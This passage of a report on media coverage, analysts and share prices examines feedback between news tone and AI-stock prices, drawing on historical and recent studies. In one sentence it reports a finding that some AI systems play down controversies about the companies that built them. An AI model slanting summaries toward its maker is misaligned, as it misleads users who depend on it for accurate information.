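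Historical evidence also links advertising to coverage. Turner, Ye and Walker (2016), in *Media Coverage and Stock Returns on the London Stock Exchange, 1825-70*, searched *The Times* of London for 580 listed companies and found 6,995 articles. A company that advertised in the newspaper was over 7% more likely to get coverage afterwards. Advertising may have bought that coverage, but the study also notes that companies that advertise tend to be better known and that an advertisement may simply bring a company to a reporter's attention. More coverage was not necessarily more favourable. *The Times* earned a lot from railway advertisements in 1845 and still attacked railway speculation. In France, by contrast, companies could pay newspapers to print articles praising them in their editorial columns.

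### The pull of striking stories

Publishers also earn money from readers, who prefer surprising stories about companies they have heard of. *Rumor Has It* (2015), by Kenneth Ahern and Denis Sosyura, tested how this affects accuracy using 501 press rumours of company mergers. Merger rumours can be checked later, and only about a third of these came true. Stories were more accurate when the journalist was experienced, knew the industry or had relevant training. Inaccurate stories tended to use vague language and to involve famous companies that interest a broad readership. The rumoured target's shares rose 4.3% on average the day the rumour appeared and lost 1.4 percentage points of that gain over the next ten trading days, so investors believed the rumours a little too readily.

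If this result carries over to revenue figures, OpenAI is the kind of company that attracts weak stories. However, revenue is harder to check than a merger because a private company may never publish it.

Striking claims can also be repeated several times without anyone checking the arithmetic. In September 2026 the economists Jared Bernstein and Ryan Cummings compared the AI investments of six large technology companies with the profits they would need. *Doubts About the AI Boom Are Seeping Into Elite Headlines*, from the US political news site Talking Points Memo, quotes Axios's summary of their study, according to which the companies would have to triple or quadruple their AI revenue next year and in every year of the next decade. Tripling for ten years multiplies revenue by 59,049, so a company with $10 billion of AI revenue would end up with about $590 trillion, several times the output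 of the world economy. Bernstein and Cummings presumably meant something less extreme, but Talking Points Memo repeated the summary unchanged and called the growth rates "pretty wild" rather than impossible.

### Publishers that sell to AI companies or sue them

Journalists who cover AI face a conflict of interest because many of their employers do business with the companies they report on. AI companies pay publishers to use their articles, and *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026) reports about 280 such licensing deals by April 2026, including those with owners of other kinds of content. One of the largest in news is between OpenAI and News Corp, which owns *The Wall Street Journal*. *The Economics of AI Training Data* (2025) reports that it is worth more than $250 million over five years, partly in cash and partly in credits. The French newspaper *Le Monde* shares a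 quarter of its licensing revenue with its journalists.

*Great Disappearance Acts Generative Search and Shadow Banning* (2026) recounts that authors and publishers sued OpenAI in 2023, and that it then started signing licences with many publishers, including the *Financial Times*. *The New York Times* sued OpenAI in December 2023 and has a financial interest in the outcome. The newspaper also has a business tie to the AI industry, as *A Sustainable AI Economy Needs Data Deals That Work for Generators* (2026) lists its 2025 licensing deal with Amazon, a major shareholder in Anthropic.

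These interests could lead publishers with licences to go easy on the companies that pay them, and publishers with lawsuits to be harsh. No published study seems to have tested either prediction, and the best-known cases from late 2026 do not fit the first. The *Financial Times* broke the October story about OpenAI's revenue, and *The Wall Street Journal* broke the December story about missed targets. Inquisitr's *Nvidia drops nearly 8% as Nasdaq falls 2.4% in AI-led stock slide* (2026) blamed the December story, together with news of Nvidia's possible filing delay, for that day's losses. OpenAI pays the publishers of both newspapers.

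Two stories are weak evidence, because people outside a newsroom can't see the articles that editors dropped or softened. The size of the payments gives some reason to be less suspicious, at least of large publishers. News Corp's deal is worth about $50 million a year, less than 1% of its annual revenue of more than $8 billion. There would be more reason for suspicion if a small magazine relied on one AI company for a tenth of its income.

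Researchers could test the predictions fairly easily because the deals began on different dates. They could compare the wording of a publisher's stories about OpenAI before and after its deal, using its stories about AI companies that pay it nothing as a control. A change that appeared only in the OpenAI stories would suggest that the deal caused it.

AI companies may also shape coverage after publication, when people ask a chatbot to summarise the news. *Corporate Loyalty* (2026) reports that some AI systems play down controversies about the companies that made them. It is unclear whether they also play down bad news about revenue or cash burn.

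### When coverage follows prices

Companies, advertisers and readers influence the press, and so do share prices. The best evidence on how much share prices matter comes from the Railway Mania of the 1840s. Promoters launched more than 1,000 British railway companies in 1844 and 1845. An index of railway shares doubled between mid-1843 and the summer of 1845, fell steeply that autumn, and ended the decade well below where it had started. Most investors could get information only from newspapers and periodicals, since analysts did not yet cover shares and companies usually did not have to send out accounts. Press enthusiasm should therefore have been especially likely to inflate a bubble.

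The *Railway Times*, the leading railway weekly, had a strong motive to keep the boom going because railway companies' advertisements earned it an estimated £14,000 a week and made up 55% of its words in 1845. In the general press, *The Times* and *The Economist* warned repeatedly against speculation, and some people at the time blamed *The Times* for the crash. The *Railway Times* devoted its leading article to this accusation for nine weeks running.

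Campbell and colleagues digitised every page of the *Railway Times* from 1843 to 1850, along with *The Economist*'s front pages and railway section. They also collected weekly prices for 591 railway shares and for the 22 largest companies in other industries. They measured how positive the articles were with software that counts positive words. Such software makes mistakes, and they note that it would probably score "no need for fear" as negative, so they also read the articles from the four years around the peak and scored them by hand as positive, neutral or negative, with separate scores for reports of past events and for forecasts.

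They then asked whether the press could predict share prices. In slightly simplified notation, their main equation is

Rₜ = Σ (aₖRₜ₋ₖ + bₖNₜ₋ₖ + cₖWₜ₋ₖ + dₖPₜ₋ₖ) + error, for k = 1 to 4

R is the week's return on railway shares, N is the return on other shares, W is the number of words the publication printed, and P is how positive those words were. The subscript t − k means k weeks earlier. If optimistic articles pushed prices up, the d coefficients would be positive and statistically significant. Putting P on the left-hand side instead tests whether the press reacted to prices.

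Returns on both railway and other shares affected how positive the *Railway Times*' editorials were in the following weeks. Neither the software's score for the *Railway Times* nor its hand-scored forecasts explained later railway returns, and the forecast coefficients were negative, whereas hype should produce positive ones. There was some sign that favorable reports of past events preceded higher returns, as one would expect if investors were learning facts from the newspaper.

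Editorials warning about railway shares did not reliably lower their prices. Shares rose by an average of 0.38% in the week after a railway editorial in *The Times*, and by the same amount after one in *The Economist*. They tended to fall two weeks after *The Economist*'s editorials, but after four weeks the total change was indistinguishable from zero. The editorials of October 1845, just before the crash, mostly repeated arguments the two papers had been making for up to five months. Companies mentioned often in the press had higher returns during the boom and lower ones in the downturn, but differences in size and other characteristics explained this.

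Campbell and colleagues conclude that press sentiment neither worsened the mania nor ended it. They think dividends drove prices. Railways raised dividends during the boom. In the autumn of 1845, a poor harvest and many competing new lines gave investors reason to expect cuts, which came from 1847 onwards. In the toy model's terms, prices affected coverage, but coverage had almost no effect on prices, so this path added almost nothing to g.

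The study could have missed some effects. The equation uses only data from earlier weeks, so it cannot detect any effect an article had on prices within days. More than half of the weekly observations had no recorded trade, and the researchers treated those share prices as unchanged, which makes any quick response harder to detect. The 16 *Economist* editorials were too few to reveal a modest effect.

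Other historical research on the mania blames the press much more. It finds that many new financial journals were founded during the boom to help market railway shares, and that many railway companies were fraudulent, far more than historians had believed. After the crash, the newspapers that had profited most lost market share, and the journals that existed to promote railways closed. Campbell and colleagues' own circulation figures are consistent with this account. Between 1845 and 1850, the *Railway Times* lost 76% of its circulation and the *Railway Record*, founded in 1844, lost 83%, while *The Economist* gained 32%. Readers may have left because of bad advice, but many would have cancelled a railway weekly anyway once they no longer owned railway shares.

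The two conclusions conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different shares. Campbell and colleagues measured the prices of shares already trading in London and left advertisements out of their measure of sentiment. The promotional journals helped new companies, some of them fraudulent, find their first investors, which they could do without moving the price of an established line like the Great Western. Campbell and colleagues acknowledge that the advertisements may have indirectly contributed to the boom in new companies. For AI, this suggests watching funding rounds and new listings as well as the daily share prices of large companies, since press promotion may matter most where buyers have the least information.

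### Counting stories about an AI bubble

A researcher could apply the same method to the present boom by counting articles about an "AI bubble" each week through 2025 and 2026 and comparing the counts with AI share prices to see which moved first. Nobody appears to have published such a count, so whether bubble coverage led or followed the market is unknown.

The available evidence on how journalists choose and frame these stories is impressionistic. On 30 September 2026, Talking Points Memo observed that economists had long argued that AI spending was unsustainable, and that in the past week or so the argument had spread to publications for technology executives and Washington insiders. One example was a newsletter from The Information about stalled stock market listings. Oura, which makes fitness rings, had postponed its listing the day before, and two other companies had postponed theirs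 earlier in the month.

The doubts in that newsletter came after trouble had already appeared in the market but a week before share prices fell on 8 October, so the coverage could have followed the market or influenced it. Oura's postponement came on the same day as the Axios report of $70 billion in revenue, so readers that week could find support for either a boom or a bubble.

Bubble articles should be measured as a share of all AI coverage, because their number will rise simply as journalists write more about AI. A search for the phrase will also include articles that reject the idea of a bubble. As in the railway study, reports of a price fall should be counted separately from predictions of one, because a report published after AI stocks have fallen doesn't show whether the press predicted the fall.

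## How far news coverage moves share prices

Even if articles about an AI bubble turned out to lower AI share prices, it would still matter whether they gave investors new information or only made them more pessimistic.

### From article to price

An article can move a share price by giving investors a fact they didn't have. For example, few people besides OpenAI's investors knew the $50 billion figure before 8 October. No investor can follow thousands of companies, so an article can also move a price by drawing attention to facts that were already public. Most people who read about a company for the first time can buy its shares but have none to sell, so attention alone should push prices up more often than down. An article's tone may also affect readers who already know everything in it.

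A fall in share price caused by mood alone should reverse, as in the toy model, while a fall caused by a new fact should last. Researchers therefore check whether a price move reverses within days to help judge whether tone or new information caused it.

*Giving Content to Investor Sentiment* (Tetlock, 2007) took this test from economic models with two kinds of investor. Noise traders hold partly random beliefs about future dividends. Better-informed traders know roughly what shares are worth, but they dislike risk and have limited money, so they only gradually buy what the noise traders sell. The models also predict heavy trading when the mood is unusually pessimistic or optimistic, because the two groups then disagree more and so trade more with each other. There would be no obvious reason to expect this if coverage only conveyed facts.

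The reversal test needs a lot of data. US share indexes typically move about 1% a day, and the measured effects of tone are around a tenth of that or less. Detecting an average effect of 0.08% with reasonable confidence takes roughly (2 × 1 / 0.08)², or 625, trading days, so the test can't be run on one day's fall in AI shares.

Attention also complicates the test, because a price can change permanently when people finally notice old facts. The best-known example is EntreMed, a small US biotechnology company. On a Sunday in May 1998, *The New York Times* ran a prominent story about a possible cancer treatment in which EntreMed had an interest. The company's shares closed at about $12 on the Friday before the story and about $52 on the Monday after it. The economists Gur Huberman and Tomer Regev showed that the scientific journal *Nature* and several newspapers, including the *Times*, had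 reported the research more than five months earlier.

The price fell back somewhat but stayed above $30 for the next three weeks. By the reversal test, much of the move looks like a response to information, although the story contained almost none that was new. The shares may have been undervalued before the story because hardly anyone had read about the research, or overpriced for weeks after it because investors who thought so couldn't or didn't bet against them. Engelberg and Parsons (2009), in *The Causal Impact of Media in Financial Markets*, find the case convincing but point out that nobody can dissect every news event this closely. EntreMed was also tiny, and researchers know about it because the jump was so extreme, so it's a poor guide to how a front-page story would affect Nvidia's shares.

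### The tone of a daily market column

Tetlock's data came from "Abreast of the Market", a daily *Wall Street Journal* column about the previous day's trading. A computer program counted how many words in each column from 1984 to 1999 fell into each of 77 categories, and a statistical procedure combined the counts into one score. Tetlock called the score pessimism because it mostly reflected negative words and words implying weakness. To avoid hindsight, he calculated each year's scores with weights estimated from the year before.

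The column suits the test because its writer usually started work between 2:30 and 3 p.m., before the market closed, and mainly explained price moves that had already happened. It probably contained little that professional traders didn't know.

When the column was one standard deviation gloomier than average (gloomier than about five columns out of six), the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of large US companies, fell by an extra 8.1 basis points (0.081%) the next day, or about 8 cents on a $100 share. Over the next four trading days, the index regained 6.8 basis points, and the remaining 1.3 was too small to distinguish from zero. Trading volume rose after both unusually gloomy and unusually cheerful columns, as the models with noise traders predict.

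If the column did contain some late news, readers who were slow to act on it could have produced part of this pattern. Tetlock checked by ignoring all price changes before 10 a.m. the next morning, by which point anyone could have acted on the column's facts. This shrank the effect by a quarter at most. The effect was stronger in the 1990s than in the 1980s, when it was barely detectable with two of the three versions of the score. It also lasted longer for small companies, whose shares lost about five basis points relative to those of large companies over the week and had not recovered them by its end.

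García's *Sentiment during recessions* (2012) repeated Tetlock's analysis using two financial columns published in *The New York Times* between 1905 and 2005. The study converted 55,307 scanned images into text and matched them to 27,449 trading days. A one standard deviation rise in pessimism lowered the Dow the next day by 3.5 basis points in normal times and by 12 in recessions. The effect had the same direction in 18 of the 20 recessions. Unlike Tetlock, García found that positive words mattered as well as negative ones.

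Psychologists have found that anxious people are more receptive to advice, even bad advice, and García thinks this explains the difference. García considers it unlikely that journalists instead write more informative columns in recessions, partly because newspapers cut staff then. The columns also tracked the day's prices about equally closely in recessions and at other times, after García adjusted for the bigger price swings of recessions.

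The effect was strongest on Mondays and after holidays during recessions, when a gloomy column lowered the index by nearly 27 basis points. Most businesses closed at weekends for much of the century, so there was little news to report, but more people bought and read the Sunday paper. The drop therefore seems to reflect readers' mood more than new information.

García's reversals are less clear than Tetlock's. Over the whole century, more than half of the initial move disappeared within four days. In recessions, when the effect was largest, about half did, but the estimate is so noisy that García could not rule out that there was no reversal at all. Some of the recession effect may have been a response to new information, because the *Times* was one of only two main newspapers with regular business coverage for much of the period.

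Even 12 basis points is small next to the Dow's daily standard deviation in recessions, which was 141 basis points. And neither Tetlock nor García could show that the columns caused the moves, because a column might record a mood that traders already had and would have acted on anyway. The reversal test can show whether prices moved on mood or on facts, but not whether the column caused the mood.

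### When coverage changes by accident

To show that coverage itself does something, researchers need it to change for reasons unrelated to the company. Engelberg and Parsons put the problem in a formula:

dD = (∂D/∂X) dX + (∂D/∂M)(∂M/∂X) dX + (∂D/∂M)(∂M/∂Y) dY

D is investors' demand for a share and M is media coverage. X stands for the company's news and whatever else interests investors about it, and Y for things that affect only coverage, such as a bigger story that takes up space in the paper. The first term is the trading that would happen without newspapers, the second is the extra trading from coverage that the company's news attracts, and the third is the trading that results from changes in coverage caused by Y. An ordinary comparison of coverage and trading combines all three. To isolate ∂D/∂M, the effect of coverage itself, researchers have to find a change in Y.

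Their example is DTE Energy, a Detroit company. In November 2007 the *Detroit News* reported its quarterly earnings, which had risen from $1.06 to $1.16 a share. In February 2008 the company's earnings nearly doubled, from $0.80 to $1.56, but the paper did not report them while a scandal over the city's mayor dominated the local news. Trading was 21% heavier after the first announcement than after the second. The article may explain the difference, but investors may have had other reasons to find the first announcement more interesting.

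Engelberg and Parsons compared investors in different cities who faced the same earnings announcement. They used the trading records of one large discount broker's customers from 1991 to 1996, before most people read news online, and matched the customers to the local newspapers of 19 US cities. When a local paper covered an S&P 500 company's earnings, small investors nearby traded its shares almost 50% more. The link held after the researchers allowed for each city's usual interest in each company and for everything specific to each announcement.

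Differences in publication dates and bad weather strengthened the case that local news coverage causes local trading. Some papers printed a story a day or two later than others, perhaps because of their deadlines, and local trading rose on the day the story appeared and not before. When blizzards or hailstorms kept newspapers from reaching readers, the link between local coverage and local trading disappeared, though the papers carried much the same articles. It's hard to explain this unless people traded because they had read the paper. But the result is about trading volume, not prices. A few thousand customers of one broker could hardly move the price of an S&P 500 company, and since coverage raised selling as well as buying, much of the effect on prices would cancel out.

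*Journalists and the Stock Market* (Dougal, Engelberg and colleagues, 2011) tests whether coverage moves share prices by using the rota of the journalists who wrote the column "Abreast of the Market" from 1970 to 2007. Twenty-five of them wrote at least 50 columns each, and they often alternated on a fixed timetable. For 12 weeks in 1972, for example, Rosenberg wrote every Friday's column and Hillery wrote all the others. A fixed timetable cannot depend on what the market is about to do, so if shares regularly did better after one journalist's columns than after another's, the writing is the likely reason.

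Dougal and colleagues found such differences. Standard predictors such as recent returns, volume and the day of the week explained 2.8% of the variation in the Dow's daily returns. Adding the names of that day's and the previous day's columnists raised this to 3.8%, and allowing each columnist's effect to depend on the previous day's market raised it to 5%. Some of this gain comes simply from adding variables, which always improves the fit a little. Fifty meaningless variables would add about half a percentage point in a sample of 9,592 days, which is half of the first gain, but the rest is too large to put down to chance.

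An editor might choose a particular writer after a crash, so the researchers replaced each day's actual author with a prediction based on who had written the day before and on the same day a week earlier. The columnists still mattered as a group, but the results for individual writers were weaker.

The most useful finding for the feedback loop is that one columnist amplified the previous day's market move while another damped it. After a 1% rise, the Dow tended to rise a further 0.32% on days with a column by David McLean and to fall 0.21% on days with one by Karen Talley. McLean wrote only 103 columns, which by a rough calculation gives the 0.32% figure a margin of error of about 0.2 percentage points either way. Talley wrote 915, so the estimate for her columns is more reliable.

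Peress (2014), in *The Media and the Diffusion of Information in Financial Markets*, studied national newspaper strikes in several countries. On strike days, trading volume fell by 12%, and both price swings during the day and differences between individual shares' returns fell by 7%. The overall market return did not change. Peress concludes that newspapers make prices more accurate by spreading the previous day's news to people who had missed it. If so, much of the effect of coverage on prices is useful. The unchanged average return doesn't rule out exaggeration by newspapers, though, because exaggerated good and bad news would cancel out over many strike days.

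### The dot-com boom

These studies find small effects, but they cover ordinary days or recessions, and booms might be different. *The Role of the Media in the Internet IPO Bubble* (Bhattacharya, Galpin and colleagues, 2009) is the main study of this. It covers 458 newly public internet companies and 458 similar newly public companies in other businesses. The researchers read all 171,488 news items about these companies from 1996 to 2000 and classified each as good, neutral or bad.

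Journalists were more positive about internet companies than about non-internet companies while prices soared, and more negative about them while prices collapsed. From the start of 1997 to the market's peak on 24 March 2000, internet shares returned 1,646 percentage points more than the others. The difference in news coverage could account for only 2.9% of that gap, or about 48 points.

The result agrees with the study of the Railway Mania, which also found that the press mostly followed prices. It's good evidence against the idea that flattering articles about particular companies inflated the bubble, but much weaker evidence about stories in general. The researchers counted news about single companies and compared internet companies with others, so they left out articles about how the internet would change all of business. They also left out conversations, television chatter and the example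 of a neighbour who had got rich. An enthusiastic story about one internet company may also have led people to buy another, which would raise the second company's price without adding to its news.

The 97% that news coverage doesn't explain therefore can't all be attributed to fundamentals. Some of it could come from a shared belief in a "new economy", which the study didn't measure. Such a belief would have raised the share prices of all 458 internet companies together, however the press covered each one.

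In *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?*, Shen (2026) sorted 7,787 *Wall Street Journal* articles about the risks of AI into themes, measured each theme's daily coverage, and tested whether shares more sensitive to a theme earned different returns. Only one of four themes, misinformation, had a reliable link with returns, and coverage of that theme peaked mostly on news about AI laws and policy. These articles are about harm from AI, not profits, but the same method applied to talk of an AI boom or bubble would capture what the dot-com study had to leave out.

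### When software reads the news

In all these studies, people read the articles. Trading firms now also use software to score news within moments of publication, and since 2023 large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT, have taken over some of this scoring. If a model detects something that human readers miss, its owner can profit. Widespread use of such models could also change how strongly prices react to coverage.

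The evidence on whether language models can predict returns from news is mixed. Alejandro Lopez-Lira and Yuehua Tang found that ChatGPT's ratings of headlines predicted the next day's returns on individual shares. Chen, Tang and colleagues (2025) studied the market as a whole in *ChatGPT and DeepSeek*. They had GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, label the *Wall Street Journal*'s front-page headlines and alerts from 1996 to 2022 as good or bad news. A high share of good news in one month predicted higher market returns over the following six months, but it explained only 1.4% of the variation in the next month's return. Bad news did not predict returns, which they take to mean that investors react to it at once but are slow to absorb good news.

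The model's predictions may have unintentionally drawn on information about later events. GPT-3.5 was trained on text written up to September 2021, so when it judged a headline from 2008, its training had already included text about the crash. Chen and colleagues respond that the predictions were no worse after September 2021, but that comparison rests on only 15 months of data, which is too short to settle the matter.

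Other studies found less evidence of a link between tone and share prices. In *Evaluating Financial Sentiment in the Age of AI*, Bisharat and Hean (2026) ran 12 tools, from simple word lists to recent language models, on 221 earnings announcements by 15 large US companies. Several tools' scores correlated with how far earnings had beaten or missed forecasts, but none had a significant link with the share price's move the next day. With 221 announcements, though, the study could easily miss a correlation smaller than about 0.13, and an effect the size of Tetlock's would be far smaller. Verma, Dhanuka and colleagues (2026) reached a similar result with headlines in *Quantitative Analysis of Media Bias and Stock Price Dynamics*. From 6.28 million headlines, they kept 90,579 that were really about one of 26 big US companies. Tone and returns were linked at a few of the companies but not across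 the group.

The results may be weak partly because the price has usually moved before the article appears. In *Buy the Rumor, Sell the News*, Kargarzadeh, Khaledian and colleagues (2026) used a language model and a smaller program trained on its answers to sort 4.57 million articles about roughly 3,000 US companies, published between 2023 and 2026. They tracked each share's return beyond what the overall market would predict. Over the five trading days before publication and the day itself, prices moved an average of 0.58% in the direction of the news. Twenty trading days later, that average had shrunk to 0.20%.

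Most of this large apparent reversal arises because shares in the sample tended to lag the researchers' benchmark whether or not they were in the news, so it is weak evidence of overreaction. Since 73% of the articles that took a side were positive, the lag made good news seem to wear off. Once the researchers subtracted it, using shares with neutral coverage as a control, the average drift in the second to fourth week after publication was close to zero for both good and bad news. A trading strategy that bet against small companies after positive product and partnership stories earned 15.8% a year before costs, almost the same as the 15.9% earned by betting against every small company in the news, whatever the tone.

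Results still differed by type of news. After earnings reports, prices drifted a further 0.22% in the direction of the news over those weeks, which suggests that investors were slow to absorb the numbers. After stories linking a company to wider economic trends, prices reversed by 0.34%, and after product launches by 0.18%. With 17 categories tested, a few will look unusual by chance, and the product-launch result is borderline after correcting for this. Still, this pattern is what one would expect from the reversal test if hard figures move prices mainly by informing investors and looser stories do so partly by changing their mood.

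Rumours resemble the leaks through which most people learn about private AI companies' finances. In 17,510 cases where a firmer report followed a rumour about a company on the same subject, the share price moved 0.36% on the day of the rumour and only 0.01% on the day of the firmer report. The study can't establish how much of the earlier movement the articles caused, because journalists often write about shares that have already moved. Restricting the analysis to first reports reduced the measured movement before and on the day of earnings news from 1.41% to 1.02%.

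Many similar models could make the loop stronger if they lead funds to misread an article in the same way, because the combined trades can push a price much further than trades whose errors are independent. Suppose 100 funds each misjudge an article by about $1 million worth of shares. If their errors are independent, they mostly cancel, and the net mistaken order is typically about $10 million (the square root of 100, times $1 million). A correlation of 0.1 between the errors raises it to about $33 million. If all 100 funds use the same model and make the same error, it is $100 million.

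There are some reasons to expect similar mistakes. Bisharat and Hean found that a general-purpose model labelled financial sentences about as accurately as one built for finance, and that Claude, Anthropic's model, performed much like the free ones. Verma and colleagues cite research in which models adopted the framing of the analysts' reports they were given. Repeated coverage could add to these mistakes. Kargarzadeh and colleagues found that 55% of articles were follow-ups to an earlier story, and a program that counted each one as new evidence would keep trading on the same fact.

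Models with similar accuracy can still make different errors. Bisharat and Hean tested models on sentences that every human judge had agreed on, which were the easy cases. Chen and colleagues found that models diverged on real headlines. DeepSeek, a Chinese model, scored the same front pages as ChatGPT, and its scores tracked an established index of investor sentiment but did not predict later returns. ChatGPT's scores had no significant link with that index. If funds used both, some of their trades would offset each other. Programs that look for overreactions could also shorten them by buying sooner after a fall that the facts don't justify. None of these studies observed what trading firms' models bought or sold, so it is unknown whether those models have strengthened or weakened the loop so far.

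### How much of a price move comes back

When feedback runs through news coverage, its strength g is the product of how much a price fall increases pessimism in coverage and how much that pessimism lowers the price again. García measured both. In normal times, a 1% fall in the Dow made that day's columns 0.41 standard deviations more pessimistic, and each standard deviation lowered the index by 3.5 basis points the next day. A fall of 100 basis points therefore led to a further fall of about 1.4, so g is about 0.014. In recessions, the two effects were 0.26 standard deviations and 12 basis points, so g is about 0.03.

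The result from Tetlock's numbers is even lower, at 0.005. This is probably too low, because the calculation excludes how the column responded to prices on the day the journalist wrote it.

The other studies allow rougher estimates of g. In the toy model, feedback's share of the total move equals g, so the dot-com result caps g at about 0.03 for news about individual companies. If the 7% drop in price swings during newspaper strikes came entirely from lost feedback, g would be 0.07. Peress explains the drop by newspapers' role in spreading facts, which would make g lower. The table shows how each estimate would change a fall that starts at 10%.

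| Evidence | Implied g | A 10% fall becomes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| *Wall Street Journal* column, 1984–1999 | 0.005 | 10.05% |
| *New York Times* columns in normal times, 1905–2005 | 0.014 | 10.1% |
| *New York Times* columns in recessions | 0.03 | 10.3% |
| News about individual dot-com companies, 1997–2000 | up to 0.03 | 10.3% |
| Newspaper strikes | up to 0.07 | 10.8% |
| Columnist who amplified most moves (McLean) | 0.32 | 14.7% |
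| Columnist who damped them (Talley) | −0.21 | 8.3% |

The last two rows are for individual writers, and a newspaper with several columnists would fall somewhere between them. For coverage as a whole, g plausibly lies between zero and about 0.1. The EntreMed case is consistent with this range because the article did not respond to a price move. Its effect therefore belongs to the first shock, x, which can be large even when g is small.

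The range applies best to large companies in the few days after a price move of ordinary size. It could be higher for a 15% fall in one AI share, which gets far more attention than a 1% dip in the Dow. García found that the effect of tone in recessions grew roughly in proportion to how gloomy the columns were, even at the extremes, but few of those columns described a crash. Even so, a powerful loop would require a much larger effect. For g to reach 0.5 through this path, a column one standard deviation gloomier than usual would have to lower share prices by about 1.9% the next day, sixteen times what García measured in recessions.

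## How analysts and short sellers shape views of AI companies

Many of the opinions in news stories about AI shares come from sell-side analysts, who work at banks and brokers and publish research on companies for investors. An analyst's report usually contains forecasts of revenue and profit, a price target (the price the analyst expects the shares to reach in about a year), and a rating such as "buy" or "sell" that summarizes the expected gain or loss. At Merrill Lynch around 2000, a "buy" rating meant an expected rise of more than 20%, "accumulate" a rise of 10% to 20%, and "neutral" anything from a 10% fall to a 10% rise, according to the SEC's complaint against Henry Blodget, then the bank's senior internet analyst.

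Readers rarely pay directly for analysts' research. Merrill Lynch, for example, funded its research department from its other businesses, including investment banking, which earns fees by selling companies' new shares and bonds. Brokers also earn commissions when clients trade, and a "buy" rating can bring in trades from any client, while a "sell" rating mainly interests people who already own the shares. Both kinds of income encourage optimistic ratings. Across the 3,000 biggest US companies, 63% of analysts' ratings are buys and 4.2% are sells, according to Bloomberg data in The Star's *SpaceX hailed as the next industrial platform* (2026).

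Journalists quote analysts because analysts know a company's figures and can explain them quickly. In late November, when Anthropic's shares had slipped below their $83 listing price, *Wall Street calls Anthropic 'a steal' and 'generational opportunity'* (Chittum, 2026) cited three brokers that recommended buying and said that "experts" did not think the fall doomed the company. The article also used a revenue forecast from Goldman Sachs, one of the two banks that led the share sale. It quoted a sceptic, Ken Mahoney, who runs an investment firm and is not a sell-side analyst.

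### How a price target can follow the price

Analysts often set a price target by multiplying forecast earnings per share by a price-to-earnings ratio, usually that of similar companies.

Suppose an analyst expects a chipmaker to earn $5 a share next year, and similar companies trade at 20 times their expected earnings. The analyst's price target is 20 × $5 = $100. The shares cost $80, so the analyst expects a gain of 25% and rates them a buy. Over the next six months, enthusiasm for AI raises share prices across the industry by half. Similar companies now trade at 30 times expected earnings, and the chipmaker's shares cost $120. The analyst still expects earnings of $5, but the target is now 30 × $5 = $150, again 25% above the price, so the rating is still "buy". A headline about the higher target would sound like good news about the company, although its expected earnings have not changed.

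A higher multiple can be justified, for example if investors have good reason to expect faster growth in later years. The method is also reasonable for comparing one chipmaker with another. But it can't show that chipmakers as a group are too expensive, because the multiple comes from their own share prices.

Two of the first analysts to cover Anthropic forecast similar revenue but set different price targets because they differed on how much investors would pay for that revenue. Citizens, a US bank, forecast revenue of $137 billion in 2027 and set a target of $125 a share, according to 金融界's *Citizens Bank首次覆盖Anthropic 给予跑赢大盘评级及125美元目标价* (2026). The broker Needham expected growth of 156%, which implies roughly the same revenue, but set a target of $150. Anthropic has about 13 billion shares, counting those it may still have to issue. Citizens' target therefore values the company at about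 12 times its 2027 revenue and Needham's at nearly 15 times, while the listing price valued it at about 8 times.

Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida who studies listings, thinks analysts base many price targets on the share price itself. His example is SpaceX, the rocket company that listed in June 2026 and owns xAI, which develops the chatbot Grok. Tully (2026) reports in *SpaceX stock falls back to earth* that seventeen of the banks that had sold the shares set price targets in early July, nine of them between $200 and $225 and five between $235 and $250. SpaceX was losing money and its value depended on businesses that barely existed, so independent estimates should have varied widely. Ritter concludes that analysts avoided standing out by adding a similarly large increase to the current price.

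If investors treat such price targets as independent evidence, part of every price rise feeds back into the price. In the toy model, if a 10% rise lifts targets by 10% and investors respond by paying another 1%, this feedback adds 0.1 to g. Nobody appears to have measured this response for AI shares.

### What dot-com analysts published and what they thought

*Conflict of Interest and the Credibility of Underwriter Analyst Recommendations* (Michaely and Womack, 1999) studied companies that listed in 1990 and 1991. Analysts at the companies' underwriters, the banks that sold their new shares to investors, issued about 50% more buy recommendations on them than analysts at other firms did. Shares rose 2.7% when an underwriter's analyst recommended them and 4.4% when another analyst did, so investors discounted the underwriters' advice. They didn't discount it enough, because over the first year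 the shares that underwriters had recommended did about 18 percentage points worse than those recommended by other analysts.

An underwriter's analyst may honestly be too optimistic, because a company choosing among banks tends to pick the one that values it most highly. Michaely and Womack found that the same banks gave better advice on companies that other banks had underwritten. That rules out plain incompetence but not honest over-optimism about the companies a bank wins, because share returns don't show what an analyst believed.

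E-mails can show why an analyst chose a rating, and after the dot-com crash regulators read thousands of them. In January 2001 Merrill Lynch began covering GoTo.com, an internet advertising company from which it had won business. According to the SEC, a banker had understood that Merrill Lynch would wait until the shares reached $10, then rate them neutral for the coming year and buy for the longer term. The shares passed $10, and Henry Blodget, Merrill Lynch's internet analyst, published that rating. The same day a client asked him what was interesting about GoTo except banking fees, and Blodget replied "nothin". In May GoTo told Merrill Lynch that it was leaning towards another bank for its next share sale. A few hours later an analyst sent Blodget a draft downgrade, which he approved with an obscenity. The downgrade had a sound reason too, because GoTo's shares had doubled in a month and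 Blodget had already told a client that they were overpriced. But in the days before, he had let two reports recommending the shares go out.

Blodget never rated an internet share "reduce" or "sell" between 1999 and 2001. A junior colleague told a client's managers that Merrill Lynch's scale ran from 1 to 5, "but we don't cover anything below a 3."

Jack Grubman, the leading telecoms analyst of the time, worked at Salomon Smith Barney, which belonged to Citigroup. The SEC said in its complaint against Grubman that the bank earned more than $790 million in fees over three years from companies he covered, and that he was paid more than $48 million. In November 1999 he raised his rating of AT&T to "buy" after Citigroup's co-chief executive, who sat on AT&T's board, asked him to take a fresh look at the company. Grubman had asked the same man to help get his children into a selective preschool,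 and later said privately that this was why he had upgraded the shares. AT&T then hired the bank for a share sale, from which the bank earned $63 million.

Grubman also cut his price targets as share prices fell. In February 2001 he repeated a "buy" rating on Focal Communications, a small phone company, with a target of $30 when the shares cost $15.50. That day he said privately that the rating should be "underperform". By the end of April the shares had fallen to $6.48 and he had cut the target to $15, still more than twice the price. Earlier that month the bankruptcy of a similar company had convinced him that he should downgrade Focal and five others. The head of investment banking told him not to, because it would anger clients, and Grubman kept all six at "buy" for two to six months.

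For 2000, the bank's investment bankers ranked Grubman first among all its analysts, while the brokers who sold shares to ordinary customers ranked him last.

### The 2003 settlement and its end

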